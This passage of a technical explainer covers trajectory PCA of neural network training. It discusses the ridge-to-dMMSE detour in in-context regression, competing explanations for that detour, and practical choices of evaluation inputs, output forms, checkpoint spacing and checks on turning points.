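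5. For random walks of T equal steps, the largest eigenvalue of a block is about 4T²/π². The total variation is 23 × T²/2 from the repeated eigenvalues plus T²/6 from the remaining combination. Two components then explain about 7%.

The observed figure is about three times the limit in step 4, so the runs must share directions. The limit could fail if a few runs varied far more than the rest, but for two runs alone to account for 27.5%, each would need more than three times the average variation. There is no reason to expect this from the ideal predictors, since the squared length of the dMMSE vector for M = 1, measured from zero and ignoring noise, is only about 1.4 times that of ridge.

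However, the 24 networks would be expected to share a direction even if none of them passed near ridge, because they all start as the same function and learn to predict the same answers to the same 512 sequences. The calculation rules out the possibility that the runs are unrelated, but it does not establish what the shared directions mean. The evidence for interpreting the second direction as a choice between ridge and dMMSE comes from the fixed points, the out-of-distribution loss and the loadings.

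### A tradeoff between loss and complexity

To explain the detour, Carroll and colleagues used the Bayesian rule that Hoogland and colleagues had applied to stages, with ridge and dMMSE as the competing solutions. If dMMSE has the lower loss and the higher LLC, a learner with n samples switches from ridge to dMMSE once n/log n exceeds the difference in LLC divided by the difference in loss.

The delay depends strongly on the difference in loss. To illustrate with made-up numbers, if the LLC of dMMSE is 50 higher and its loss is 0.01 lower, the switch comes at about 55,000 samples. If its loss is only 0.001 lower, the switch comes at about 670,000 samples.

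- With few tasks, dMMSE is both simpler and more accurate than ridge, so training should go straight to it.
- With an intermediate number, dMMSE is more accurate but more complex, so training should approach ridge first and leave it later as M increases.
- With many tasks, dMMSE is barely more accurate and much more complex, so training should stay at ridge for a very long time.

The measurements support the first half of this explanation. The gap in loss between the ideal predictors shrinks as M grows. Among networks that end at dMMSE, the estimated LLC rises with M and passes the value for ridge at about the task diversity where the detour begins.

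Above M = 32, though, the estimates for these networks level off. A network that stores 128 tasks should be more complex than one that stores 32, and the explanation depends on that increase to account for the increasingly late switches. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the networks may only partly implement dMMSE. Another problem is that the sampling procedure had not fully settled for the final checkpoints of the low-M runs. For M of 362 and above, no network ends at dMMSE, so the complexity of dMMSE cannot be estimated there, and the claim that it is much more complex in the third case is untested.

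LLC estimates made during training are also mixed. For some of the smaller intermediate pools, the LLC jumps at about the time the network leaves ridge, as it should if the explanation is right. For the larger ones, the jump is weak or absent, possibly because every model's LLC was declining at that stage.

The threshold itself is the most awkward fact. Under the Bayesian rule, any advantage in loss eventually outweighs any difference in complexity, so every network should leave ridge in the end. Carroll and colleagues consider four reasons why some don't:

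- The network may be too small to implement dMMSE for a large pool. The lower thresholds of smaller networks fit this, although 256 tasks amount to just 2,048 coefficients and the main network has 2.65 million weights.
- Training may have been too short. But near the threshold the out-of-distribution loss reached its minimum about a fifth of the way through training, which left plenty of time to depart.
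- The network may lose its ability to change, since Hoogland and colleagues had found many weights shrinking to zero at a similar stage.
- Gradient descent may simply not follow the Bayesian rule.

They reach no conclusion.

### Replications and a quantitative version

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found the same shift from generalising to memorising in three settings: linear regression, classification, and balls and urns. In the balls and urns setting, a model sees a series of draws from an urn and estimates how common each type of ball is. They measured how far each network's predictions were from those of the two ideal predictors, instead of using PCA, and expressed the result on a scale from 0 (generalising) to 1 (memorising).

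Their explanation is also a tradeoff between loss and complexity, but it yields numbers. They model a network's output as a weighted average of the two ideal predictors. The log-odds of the memorising predictor after N training steps are

γN^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK,

where ΔL is its advantage in loss and ΔK its extra complexity. They estimate complexity by compressing the code and data that a predictor needs and raising the compressed size to a power β. They fitted only α, β and γ, and in linear regression the model accounted for 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions on average.

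Wurgaft and colleagues describe the analysis by Carroll and colleagues as qualitative, because the LLC depends on the architecture and nobody can compute it for an ideal predictor. Compression avoids this difficulty and gives a value even for pools so large that no network memorises them. However, using it requires assuming that a predictor with a short description is easy for a transformer to learn, which Wurgaft and colleagues list as a limitation.

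On this account, the threshold depends on how long the network is trained. The time a network takes to leave the generalising predictor grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks, and goes to infinity as ΔL approaches zero. In the balls-and-urns task, even networks trained on many tasks drifted slowly towards memorising.

Joint trajectory PCA could also check whether the network moves between the two ideal predictors as a weighted average of them. PCA scores are linear in the outputs, so a network that moves from one predictor to the other by changing the weights of an average must follow a straight line between their points in the plane. A curved path would mean that the network passed through functions that are not mixtures of the two.

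Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, call this framework phenomenological, meaning it fits the behaviour without deriving it from the data. They analysed a setting equivalent to balls and urns, in which each document draws its words from one of D topics over a vocabulary of K words. A learner can memorise the topics only once the number of training words exceeds roughly D × K, the number of probabilities it has to estimate. The amount of data needed for the general strategy does not depend on D, so with enough topics the learner acquires that strategy first. One-layer transformers followed both rules without any fitted constants. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that a network will always leave the general strategy as the amount of training data grows, unless something constrains it.

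If the same counting applies to regression, a shortage of data is a less likely explanation for the threshold, because a pool of 362 tasks has only 2,896 coefficients and each of Carroll and colleagues' networks saw about 2.5 billion values of y. The obstacle would then lie in the network or the optimiser.

Cagnetta and Christensen also object to the word "memorising", since the learner stores topics, not documents. The same objection applies to dMMSE, which stores tasks. Carroll and colleagues' networks trained on new sequences at every step, so they could not memorise sequences by repetition.

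Two other papers agree on the role of task diversity. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the loss on new tasks rises again during training with 10 tasks but falls steadily with 100. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports that greater diversity moves transformers from retrieving known tasks to extrapolating, and makes this shift happen earlier in training.

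### Ridge as an unfinished dMMSE

Carroll and colleagues took the bend in the paths as a sign that the ridge solution, as a feature of the loss landscape, influences how the networks develop. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, class this among explanations of the change by competing circuits. They explain the change without a second solution, arguing that a network that has learned only the simpler part of dMMSE approximately implements ridge.

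They expand dMMSE as a sum of polynomials in the numbers of the input sequence. The first-degree term predicts from the average task in the pool. The main third-degree term sums y·x over the pairs and takes the inner product with the new x, which is a crude form of regression that works for any task. The terms that pull the estimate towards particular tasks in the pool have higher degrees and depend on finer statistics of the pool, such as skewness and kurtosis (how heavy the tails are). A normal distribution is fully described by its mean and covariance, so ridge lacks these terms.

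A model that learns low-degree terms first will therefore pass close to ridge before reaching dMMSE. Turnbull and Simon show this for kernel regression and for networks whose internal features stay fixed, neither of which can form circuits. In one such network, the error on new tasks fell until the network had learned the third-degree term, after 10⁵ to 10⁶ samples, and rose again beyond about 10⁷.

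They also tested transformers, keeping the pool at 256 tasks with eight coefficients each and changing only its finer statistics. The transformer kept generalising throughout training when they removed the kurtosis, and began to memorise later than usual when they reduced it to 30% of its usual value. The number of tasks can't explain this, because it was the same in every run. A rule based on complexity alone also can't easily explain it, unless these changes happen to make dMMSE harder to implement or less rewarding.

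In the joint PCA plot, a path can therefore bend towards ridge and away again without the network losing anything it has learned. The same thing happened in the imaginary network with two skills, whose second score rose and fell although neither skill declined. Here the third-degree term would be the first skill and the higher-degree terms the second. Both explanations predict the same bend, so the plot can't show which is correct.

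The polynomial account has a weakness when applied to the transformers. With eight coefficients and 16 pairs, the third-degree term recovers only 64% of the true coefficients on average, and adding the next useful term, of degree five, raises this to 85%. Ridge does considerably better with 16 pairs when there is little noise. A transformer that closely matches ridge late in a sequence has therefore learned more than the simplest part of dMMSE. Turnbull and Simon conjecture that networks able to learn features pick up the fifth-degree term early when the pool has little skewness, but they have not shown this for pools like those of Carroll and colleagues.

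## Choosing evaluation inputs, output form and checkpoints

Carroll and colleagues had to choose their evaluation sequences, the outputs to record and the checkpoints before computing any components. Each choice affects the curves, and some affect them greatly.

### The evaluation set defines distance

PCA compares checkpoints by the squared distance between their function vectors. For two functions f and g and n evaluation inputs, dividing that distance by n gives the average squared difference per input. If the inputs come at random from a distribution q, then as n grows

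(1/n) Σᵢ ‖f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)‖² → average of ‖f(x) − g(x)‖² over q.

Hoogland and colleagues use this to connect trajectory PCA with the loss. If g outputs the correct answers, the left-hand side is the mean squared error. Dividing by n rescales the scores but doesn't change the components or their shares of the variance.

Changes on inputs that q rarely produces have little effect on the average. Suppose one input in 10,000 is of a rare kind, and that between two checkpoints the output changes by 1 on the rare inputs and by 0.1 on all the others. The rare inputs add 0.0001 to the average squared difference and the others add about 0.01, so the rare inputs contribute only about 1% of the total even though their outputs change ten times as much. A random evaluation set of 1,000 inputs has a 90% chance of containing no rare inputs, in which case they contribute nothing.

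This happened with the 2024 regression model, which Hoogland and colleagues tested on sequences where the numbers in each x had variance g instead of 1. Between about 75,000 and 130,000 steps, its predictions got worse for g above roughly 3. Hoogland and colleagues write in the later version that performance on ordinary sequences kept improving, though the gains by then were small.

Such inputs are extremely rare in training. At g = 3.2, the total squared length of a sequence's eight inputs averages about 101, compared with 32 in the training data. Only about four training sequences in a billion reach 101, and the whole run used 128 million sequences. The PCA used an evaluation set of 1,024 ordinary sequences, so its curves could not have shown the deterioration.

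The kind of unusual sequence matters too. The same model kept improving on sequences with unusually large coefficients while it got worse on those with unusually large inputs. Carroll and colleagues later described this as worse performance on rare tasks of high magnitude, but in the 2024 measurements performance fell for high-magnitude inputs, not tasks.

*Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training* (2026) reports a more dramatic case. Over 10,000 steps, a transformer's validation loss on language fell steadily from about 10 to 1.2, while its accuracy on an out-of-distribution test swung between 40% and 78% in one run and between 20% and 67% in another. Function vectors taken only from ordinary validation text might not show these swings at all.

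### In-distribution, out-of-distribution and held-out inputs

In-distribution inputs suit questions about what training is directly changing, because the loss constrains the network's outputs on them. Out-of-distribution inputs are better for studying how a network generalises, or for distinguishing two candidate solutions that agree on ordinary inputs but differ elsewhere. Carroll and colleagues point out that the method works the same way for both.

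Out-of-distribution curves are harder to interpret. Training doesn't directly constrain those outputs, so they can drift as a side effect of other changes. They can also be very large. If the numbers in x have variance 100 instead of 1, a linear predictor's outputs are typically ten times their usual size, and the squared differences are a hundred times theirs. Ten such sequences would count for as much as 1,000 ordinary ones. Analysing in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs separately is safer than mixing them in one matrix.

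The inputs should normally be held out from training. A network can memorise its training examples, and its outputs on them may then change in ways that don't carry over to new examples from the same distribution. Mao and colleagues' image classifiers followed different paths on training and test images. Carroll and colleagues drew their evaluation sequences independently of the training sequences, which was almost automatic in their setting because every training batch was new.

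The inputs, including any formatting, must also stay the same from one checkpoint to the next. *Janus-MOPD* (2026), which follows a language model as it learns from several teacher models, freezes 10,000 prompts from each of five subject areas. It confirms that every checkpoint received the same inputs by comparing hashes, short fingerprints of the formatted text that change if any character changes. Without this check, a change in how the software cuts off long prompts could look like a change in the model. The prompts come from the training file, so they are not held out. Taking the same number from each area is also a choice of q, since it gives a rare subject as many inputs as a common one.

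### A root task for runs with different training data

Joint trajectory PCA needs one evaluation set for all the runs, which is hard to choose when their training data differ. Evaluating each run on its own data would put different inputs in the same column, so the distances between runs would be meaningless. A set drawn from one run's data might be out of distribution for the others.

Unlike Raventós and colleagues, Carroll and colleagues solved this by nesting the pools of tasks. They drew one long list of tasks, t₁, t₂, t₃, …, and gave each run the first M. The pool of 16 therefore contains the pool of 8, and every pool contains t₁, the root task. All 512 evaluation sequences use the root task, with new inputs and new noise.

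The drawback is that one task represents many. If the root task happened to lie close to another task in the pool, a network would need more pairs to tell them apart, and readers of the plot could mistake this accident for a general feature of memorising. The root task also makes up a different share of each run's training. It supplied all 153.6 million sequences for M = 1, about 2.4 million for M = 64, and about 4,700 for M = 32,768. For M = ∞ it is a typical task, but the network practically never saw it.

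Because the pools are nested, the first 16 tasks are in every pool of 16 or more. As a partial remedy, an analysis could leave out the smaller pools and use all 16 tasks. It would still cover every run that made a full detour through ridge.

### How many inputs

To find out how many sequences they needed, Carroll and colleagues repeated the PCA with nested sets of 1, 4, 16 and 128 sequences. The curves were fairly stable from 16 sequences upward, and 16 sequences, which give only 256 numbers per checkpoint, already produced curves resembling those from 512.

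So few sequences can be enough because the scores depend only on the inner products between checkpoints, and each inner product is a sum over sequences. The relative random error in such a sum shrinks with the square root of the number of sequences. If the sequences' contributions vary by about as much as their average, the error is about 25% with 16 sequences and 4% with 512.

The figure of 16 doesn't necessarily apply to other problems, because these sequences all came from one task and differed only in random numbers, whereas passages of text differ in language, subject and style. Stability also doesn't show that the set covers rare inputs, since two random samples that both lack them can still agree. A simple check for a new problem is to split the evaluation set in half and compare the curves from the two halves.

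### Which outputs to record

The function vector should contain only the outputs that the loss uses, unlike the 2024 regression vectors, which consisted mostly of untrained numbers.

Carroll and colleagues kept the predictions at every position because the late ones barely distinguish ridge from dMMSE. They also trained on the early predictions, so these were meaningful outputs to track.

Choosing positions works differently for language models, because in-context learning shows up late in a passage. Hoogland and colleagues took one random position from each 1,024-token passage, so only about 5% would fall among the first 50 tokens. This suits the study of induction heads but gives little weight to what a model does with a short context. Someone studying both could take a fixed number of positions from each part of the passage.

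Using one position per passage gives more varied data than using many positions from a few passages, but it takes a lot of compute. Running 10,000 full passages through 500 checkpoints means processing 5.12 billion tokens, as many as the model was trained on. Cutting each passage off after the chosen position roughly halves this.

### Logits, probabilities and standardised columns

A regression model's raw outputs are its predictions, so they need no conversion, but a language model outputs logits, and adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change its predictions.

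If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits (2, 1, 0), the softmax gives them probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 5 to every logit leaves these probabilities unchanged, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits, but it moves the function vector by √(25 + 25 + 25), or about 8.7. Changing the original logits to (1, 2, 0) makes the second token the most likely but moves the vector by only √2, or about 1.4. Since PCA works with squared distances, the meaningless shift would count more than 37 times as much as the swap.

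Step 2 of the PCA procedure subtracts each column's average over checkpoints, so it doesn't remove a shift that changes from one checkpoint to another. Subtracting the average logit separately at each position and checkpoint, before building the matrix, removes this shift. In the example, (2, 1, 0) and (7, 6, 5) both become (1, 0, −1). Computing the average requires the logits for the whole vocabulary.

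Centred logits and log-probabilities both remove the shift, but they emphasise very unlikely tokens, whereas probabilities emphasise likely ones. The table shows how far a single entry moves when its token's probability changes.

| Change in probability | Log-probability | Square root of probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
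| one in a million to one in 100 million | 4.6 | 0.0009 | 0.000001 |

On a logarithmic scale, a drop in a token's probability from nearly 1 to 0.01 is about as large as a drop from one in a million to one in a hundred million. Most tokens in a large vocabulary are very unlikely at any given position, so changes among them can dominate a PCA of logits. These changes barely affect a PCA of probabilities, which also hides any refinement of predictions already close to 0 or 1.

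Recording the square roots of the predicted probabilities is a reasonable compromise. The squared distance between two lists of square roots is 2 minus twice their overlap, and the Bhattacharyya distance that Mao and colleagues used is the negative logarithm of that overlap. When predictions are similar, the squared distance is close to twice the Bhattacharyya distance, and it works with ordinary PCA. A researcher can also record only the losses, as Olsson and colleagues did.

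Standardising, a separate decision, divides each column by its standard deviation so that all columns have the same variance. *Structural Inference* standardises its matrix, whose columns hold one measurement for each attention head, so that heads with large values don't dominate. Standardising is also right for columns in different units.

Standardising the columns is usually a bad idea when the outputs share a unit, because it magnifies columns that vary little. In the run with M = ∞, for example, the best first prediction in each sequence is always zero. If the network soon learns this, the columns for first predictions will contain mostly small errors, and standardising would give them the same weight as columns whose predictions improve during training.

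Some analyses also don't subtract the mean. *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training* applies uncentred PCA to the weights of each transformer block at 51 checkpoints. Centring subtracts the same row from every checkpoint, so it preserves the differences between them, and if the drift is constant, the first centred component still points along it. The paper's reason for not centring, that centring removes the steady drift and spreads it over all the components, is therefore mistaken.

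Without centring, the first component looks more dominant. For a long random walk measured from its starting point, the first component's share is 8/π², or 81%, compared with 61% after centring. A reader who compares an uncentred result with the usual 61% for a random walk will therefore overestimate how consistent the movement was.

### Checkpoint spacing

PCA weights every row of the trajectory matrix equally, so saving more checkpoints from a period gives that period more influence over the mean and the components. For example, the imaginary network with two skills had three checkpoints, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The table compares the first component when each state appears once and when one state appears eight times, as it would if the researcher saved many checkpoints while the network was not changing.

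| Rows in the matrix | Loading on first skill | Loading on second skill | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| each state once | 0.71 | 0.71 | 75% |
| (0, 0) eight times | 0.84 | 0.55 | 85% |
| (1, 1) eight times | 0.55 | 0.84 | 85% |

The network learned the same things in the same order each time. The extra rows move the mean towards the repeated state, and the first component turns towards the direction that best separates that state from the other two.

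Carroll and colleagues combined two sets of checkpoints, one taken every 100 steps and the other spaced logarithmically, with each checkpoint about 1.2% later than the one before, apart from rounding. The first 10,000 steps are 7% of training and supply 7% of the evenly spaced checkpoints, about two thirds of the logarithmic ones, and about a quarter of the combined set.

Carroll and colleagues then repeated the PCA with each set alone. The logarithmic and combined sets gave similar curves, but the evenly spaced set gave noticeably different ones. They concluded that logarithmic spacing may be enough to show the main features, and that other kinds of variation may dominate on a linear timescale.

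Agreement between two of the three sets doesn't make them correct. With evenly spaced checkpoints, PCA finds what varied most when every training step counts equally, and most steps come late, when a network changes slowly. Logarithmic spacing gives the period from step 100 to step 1,000 as much weight as the period from 10,000 to 100,000. Either weighting can be appropriate, but a feature that appears under only one of them depends on that choice.

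Sparse checkpoints cause false sharp corners, like those seen earlier in Olsson and colleagues' plot. Hoogland and colleagues warn that uneven spacing can produce them even with many checkpoints. In the logarithmic set, the gap between checkpoints is about 120 steps at step 10,000 and 1,200 at step 100,000. Adding the evenly spaced set keeps every gap to 100 steps or less.

Weighting each checkpoint by the stretch of training it represents, measured in steps or in the logarithm of steps, keeps densely saved periods from having extra influence. This means subtracting the weighted mean from each row, multiplying each row by the square root of its weight, and computing the components from the result. Projecting the original rows, minus the weighted mean, onto these components then gives each checkpoint's coordinates. The same saved outputs can be used for both timescales.

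*From Signals to Trajectories* (2026), a primer on brain recordings, explains that the meaning of a plot depends on whether researchers fitted PCA to individual trials or to their average, and on whether all conditions share the same axes. For networks, the equivalent decision is whether to average several training runs before fitting PCA. If five networks each acquire a skill suddenly but at different steps, their average shows a gradual improvement that none of them went through. It is better to fit PCA to the separate runs and, if an average is needed, to average the scores afterwards.

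### Smoothing

Scores are noisy because each checkpoint reflects the latest training batches. Carroll and colleagues smoothed theirs with a Gaussian kernel with a standard deviation of 20, to separate similar curves on the plots and to locate the minimum of the out-of-distribution loss. They also published the raw curves.

If the smoothing value of 20 is measured in checkpoints, it covers more training steps where checkpoints are farther apart. For the combined set, it would cover roughly 200 steps near step 1,000 and 1,800 steps near step 100,000. Smoothing would therefore blur the timing of late turns far more than early ones.

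Smoothing can also create the features researchers are looking for. It rounds off a sharp corner, and if the path is symmetric about the corner, the tip of the rounded bend is the kind of vertex that Hoogland and colleagues used to find forms. They smoothed their scores before fitting circles and recognised this danger, which is one reason they also plotted unsmoothed distances in function space. Smoothing the scores after PCA doesn't change the components, whereas smoothing the function vectors before PCA would.

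### Memory

Carroll and colleagues' joint matrix has 433 million entries and takes about 1.7 gigabytes at four bytes each, which fits on a laptop. But for a language model, the full logits at 10,000 positions and 500 checkpoints take 100 gigabytes with a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens, and a terabyte with a vocabulary of 50,000.

The scores can be computed from the table of inner products between checkpoints alone, which has 250,000 entries for 500 checkpoints. A program can load the outputs for a few positions at a time, add their contribution to each inner product in the table, and discard the outputs. Centring the finished table by rows and columns, as intensive PCA does, has the same effect as centring the original matrix. A second pass through the outputs gives the loadings.

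Random projection, which Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein used on the weights of ResNet-50-v2, is an approximation that takes less compute. However, it mixes the columns, so the loadings no longer refer to particular tokens. Recording fewer positions is simpler than either method and often good enough.

### A procedure

1. Write down the question, and choose inputs on which the possible answers would give different outputs. For runs with different training data, build in a shared part before training starts.
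2. Draw a held-out evaluation set, fix its formatting, and store a hash of it. Put out-of-distribution inputs in a separate set.
3. Save checkpoints at both even and logarithmic intervals.
4. Record only outputs that the loss uses, at early and late positions. For a language model, use the square roots of the probabilities, or subtract the average logit at each position.
5. Build the trajectory matrix and subtract the column means. Standardise the columns only if their units or natural scales differ.
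6. Compute the components and plot the raw scores against the training step. Smooth a copy if the curves are hard to read.
7. Repeat the analysis on each half of the evaluation set, and with even and logarithmic weighting of time. Report any feature that changes.
8. Find the inputs and positions with the largest loadings, keeping their signs, and check how the outputs there changed between checkpoints.

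## Reading the first component as developmental time, and testing the turns

Two networks at step 10,000 can be at very different points in their development, because one may have finished a task that the other has barely begun. Carroll and colleagues propose that the first component can act as a common clock. They say the direction of greatest variation in a time series usually reflects developmental time, so the first score moves quickly when the process does and stays level when it pauses. As evidence, they show plots in which each run's first score closely follows its loss on the evaluation set.

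### Developmental time in biology

Biologists use a closely related idea to study how cells mature. Measuring the activity of all the genes in a cell normally destroys it, so they can't follow one cell over time. Instead, they measure thousands of cells once each and arrange them by similarity. A cell's position in this arrangement is its inferred developmental time, or pseudotime. Hoogland and colleagues cite as an example *A dynamical systems treatment of transcriptomic trajectories in hematopoiesis* (Freedman, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which looks for moments when a maturing blood cell switches from one stable state to another.

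Freedman and colleagues first tried their method on a simulated network of 102 genes, where they knew when the switch happened. They reduced the data to ten principal components, placed each cell near its four closest neighbours on a map, and fitted a smooth curve through the map to obtain the pseudotimes. They sorted the cells into groups of 100 by pseudotime and measured how strongly gene activity varied along a single direction in each group. This variation spiked in the group closest to the switch. They judged the size of such spikes by comparing them with data in which they had removed the correlations between genes.

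Someone studying a network already knows the order of the checkpoints. The first score might also show how fast the network develops, which the step count doesn't show.

Fang, Gorin and Pachter (2025), in *Trajectory inference from single-cell genomics data with a process time model*, object that pseudotime has no agreed meaning and that a program can fit a trajectory to any dataset. When they simulated cells from four separate clusters, the usual analysis still produced a plausible course of development. They also point out that a biologist who orders cells by gene activity, and then tests which genes change along that order, uses the same data twice and finds too many. The same circular mistake is easy to make with networks, since outputs with large loadings are bound to change along the first score.

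Fang and colleagues prefer what they call process time, which comes from an explicit model of how cells produce and break down RNA. It measures how long ago a cell passed a chosen starting point. Trajectory PCA has no such model, so its first score is closer to pseudotime.

The component that best tracks time may not be the first. *Probabilistic modeling of bifurcations in single-cell gene expression data* used the second component as its starting estimate of pseudotime for 4,423 developing blood cells.

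### A random walk also has a clock

A steadily moving first score is weak evidence of development, because a random walk's first score also moves in one direction throughout, tracing half a cosine wave. A random walk can produce pauses too. Suppose a high-dimensional walk takes equal steps for the first fifth of the checkpoints and then stands still. Its first score moves in one direction for that fifth and then stays flat, and the first component explains 78% of the variance. A researcher could describe this curve as rapid development followed by stasis, even though the walk's steps had no preferred direction.

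The steps of such a walk are perpendicular, so the squared distance between two checkpoints is the sum of the squared step lengths between them. The running total of these squared lengths is a natural measure of time along the walk. As it grows, the score on the first component always moves in one direction, even if the steps are very unequal. But the total measures how much the outputs have changed, including changes that may not be progress.

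### Why the loss follows the first score

When the loss is the squared error on the evaluation set, much of the match between the first score and the loss follows from geometry. The match is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, even though a random walk involves no task on which performance could improve. Let a(t) be the function vector at step t, y the vector of correct answers, and p the number of entries in each.

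1. The loss is the squared distance to the correct answers divided by p, so pL(t) = ‖a(t) − y‖².
2. Measure both vectors from the mean row ā. The function vector is a(t) = ā + s₁(t)v₁ + s₂(t)v₂ + …, where the v's are the principal directions and the s's are the scores. The correct answers are y = ā + c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + r. Here c₁ is the first score that a network with perfect answers would have, and r is whatever part of y lies at right angles to all the components.
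3. By Pythagoras, pL(t) = (s₁(t) − c₁)² + (s₂(t) − c₂)² + … + ‖r‖².
4. If the path is a straight line, every score after the first is zero and only the first term changes. This leaves pL(t) = (s₁(t) − c₁)² + constant.

On a straight path, the loss is therefore a quadratic function of the first score, with its minimum at c₁. The same holds approximately on a nearly straight path, unless the correct answers lie far off the line. As long as the score doesn't pass c₁, the loss falls whenever the score moves toward c₁. If the scores are spread evenly between the start and c₁, their absolute correlation with the loss is about 0.97.

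The first score can correlate with loss even when the path isn't straight. If the last position of a long random walk is defined as the correct answer, the squared distance to it (the "loss") equals the number of steps remaining, so it falls linearly. Its correlation with the half cosine of the first score is 0.99. Much the same applies to a network that ends training close to the correct answers, so a high correlation can't distinguish learning from a random walk.

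In the joint analysis by Carroll and colleagues, geometry does not guarantee the match, because the first two components leave most of the variance unexplained and the later terms in step 3 could have changed the loss a great deal. The observed match implies that these terms either changed little during each run or changed in step with the first score. This is only a modest finding about the networks, because all the runs start from the same function and approach the same answers.

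The derivation is exact only for squared error. For a language model, one can record the square roots of the predicted probabilities. The squared distance to a perfect prediction is then 2 − 2√q at each position, where q is the probability of the correct token. This distance falls whenever the cross-entropy loss at that position falls, so the average squared distance and the average loss will usually move together, but neither determines the other.

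### What the score can add to the loss curve

Computing the first score doesn't require correct answers, so a researcher can use it on questions without a single right answer or on unusual inputs that nobody has labeled.

The score is also more sensitive than the loss late in training. If a network moves in a straight line towards the correct answers, going from 90% to 95% of the way advances the score by 5% of its full range. The squared distance to those answers falls from 1% to 0.25% of its initial value, which is hard to see on a loss curve, especially when label noise adds a constant to the loss.

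The most useful plot may be the loss against the first score. On a straight path the points lie on a parabola, and step 3 gives the exact contribution of every other component to any departure from it. For the imaginary network with two skills, the squared distance to the finished function is 1 at the middle checkpoint, and each of the two components contributes half. If the loss falls while the first score stays constant, the network is improving in a way that the first component does not capture.

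### When equal scores mean equal development

Comparing two runs at equal first scores makes sense only if several conditions hold. The runs need the same evaluation inputs and the same axes, which joint trajectory PCA provides. The score should move in one direction in both runs, and the runs should be heading for similar functions. Checkpoints with equal scores should also be close in the full function space. A test of this last condition, proposed here, is to find the closest checkpoint in one run to each checkpoint in the other, by full distance, and check whether the two have similar scores.

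Comparing development by first-component score is a serious problem for runs with different task pools, because they can end at different functions. A network trained on a single task can learn to predict almost perfectly from the start of every sequence. A network that ends at ridge can't, because it has to work out the coefficients from the pairs it has seen. Ignoring noise, ridge is only about 70% of the way along the line from zero to the correct answers. If the first component points roughly along this line, a finished ridge network scores about the same as a single-task network that still has 30% of the distance to go, even though the two are not equally developed.

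The first component can also fail as a measure of developmental time when a network learns a skill and then loses it, because the score can return to its original value even though the network is at a later point in development. The score can also stop changing while development continues. In the regression model from 2024, it stopped changing before the two long stages in which the model became simpler.

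The choice of inputs can change whether the first score moves forward or backward as training proceeds. In the networks that turned away from ridge, the squared distance to the correct answers on new tasks fell and then rose, along with the loss. A first score computed on inputs from the new tasks could therefore move backward while one computed on the root task moved forward. The spacing of the checkpoints also affects the first score as a measure of developmental time.

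The progress measure of Mao and colleagues avoids some of these problems by using fixed landmarks, so adding another run does not change its scale.

### Why the second score has to turn

If the first score moves in one direction throughout a run, the second score must have at least one turning point. This is true of any trajectory, not just a random walk, because PCA produces uncorrelated scores.

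1. Suppose the first score rises throughout the run, and suppose the second score also moves in one direction. The sign of a component is arbitrary, so we can choose it to make the second score rise too.
2. Take any two checkpoints. The later one has a first score and a second score at least as high as the earlier one's, so the product of the two differences is never negative. For the first and last checkpoints it is positive.
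3. Adding these products over all pairs of checkpoints gives a positive number. This sum is proportional to the covariance of the two scores, so the scores are positively correlated.
4. PCA scores have zero correlation, which is a contradiction. The second score must therefore turn.

The same argument applies to the third score and all later ones. A turn in a single run can be a by-product of a steady first score, so its existence is not evidence of an event. Its timing is little better as evidence. If the steps of a trajectory are perpendicular, the second score turns exactly once, at the point that splits the run into two parts whose own first components have equal variation. In the walk that stopped after a fifth of the run, the turn came about two thirds of the way through the movement, or 13% of the way through the checkpoints. An early turn therefore needs no special explanation in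 a network that changes fastest early in training.

Joint trajectory PCA loosens this constraint. The scores are uncorrelated over all the runs together, but not necessarily within each run, so two scores can both move steadily in an individual run. This makes the 2025 plots more informative than a plot of one run, because only some of the networks turn. Carroll and colleagues accept that the curves are distorted Lissajous curves, but regard the differences between the networks as meaningful.

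### The rule of independent support

Carroll and colleagues caution that a turning point is not necessarily meaningful and that independent information should ideally support it. For their own turns, which appear in the second score, they cite agreement with the minima of the out-of-distribution loss.

This is good support in that the out-of-distribution loss comes from different sequences and involves no PCA, so no formula like the one in step 3 of the loss derivation forces the two to agree. But both measurements come from the same weights, so anything that affects the whole network at a particular step, such as a change in the learning rate, could produce a turn in both.

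Comparing task pools of different sizes helps rule out the learning-rate schedule as the sole cause of the turns. Every run had the same schedule, so a turn caused by the schedule alone should come at the same step in each, but the minimum and the turn in the second score both came later for larger pools. A weaker alternative is that larger pools might slow development in general, which would delay both turns even if they marked different events.

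The exact step of a minimum also deserves some caution. Between 46 and 64 tasks, it jumps from 3,300 to 9,200, although the pool is only 1.4 times as large. The loss curve may be nearly flat for a long stretch around its minimum, so that small fluctuations determine which checkpoint is lowest. Every curve also has a lowest point, even if the network doesn't change direction there. With 724 tasks, the loss is lowest at step 39,900, but the network stays at ridge until the end. A fair comparison should therefore report how far the loss rises after its minimum, and over what range of steps it is almost as low.

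### Checks on a turning point

The table lists checks in a sensible order, from the cheapest to the most demanding. Several are proposals, at least for function vectors.

| Check | Use on function vectors |
|---|---|
| Plot each score against the training step | Hoogland and colleagues; Carroll and colleagues |
| Compare with a random walk | Hoogland and colleagues, with equal steps; matching the steps is a proposal |
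| Compute the cosine content | proposal, taken from protein research |
| Apply PCA to differences between checkpoints | proposal, taken from economics |
| Repeat with other inputs | Carroll and colleagues, with subsets of one evaluation set |
| Repeat with other random seeds | proposal |
| Inspect the loadings | Carroll and colleagues, without signs; keeping the signs is a proposal |
| Find a behavioural or internal measure that changes at the same step | Olsson and colleagues; Hoogland and colleagues; Carroll and colleagues |

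Plotting one score against another hides the timing, since a pause of 50,000 steps appears as a single point. Plotting each score against training time shows it. Hoogland and colleagues add that a few cosine-like stages can dominate both the two-dimensional plot and the explained variance, so a resemblance to a Lissajous curve does not justify dismissing every turn in the plot.

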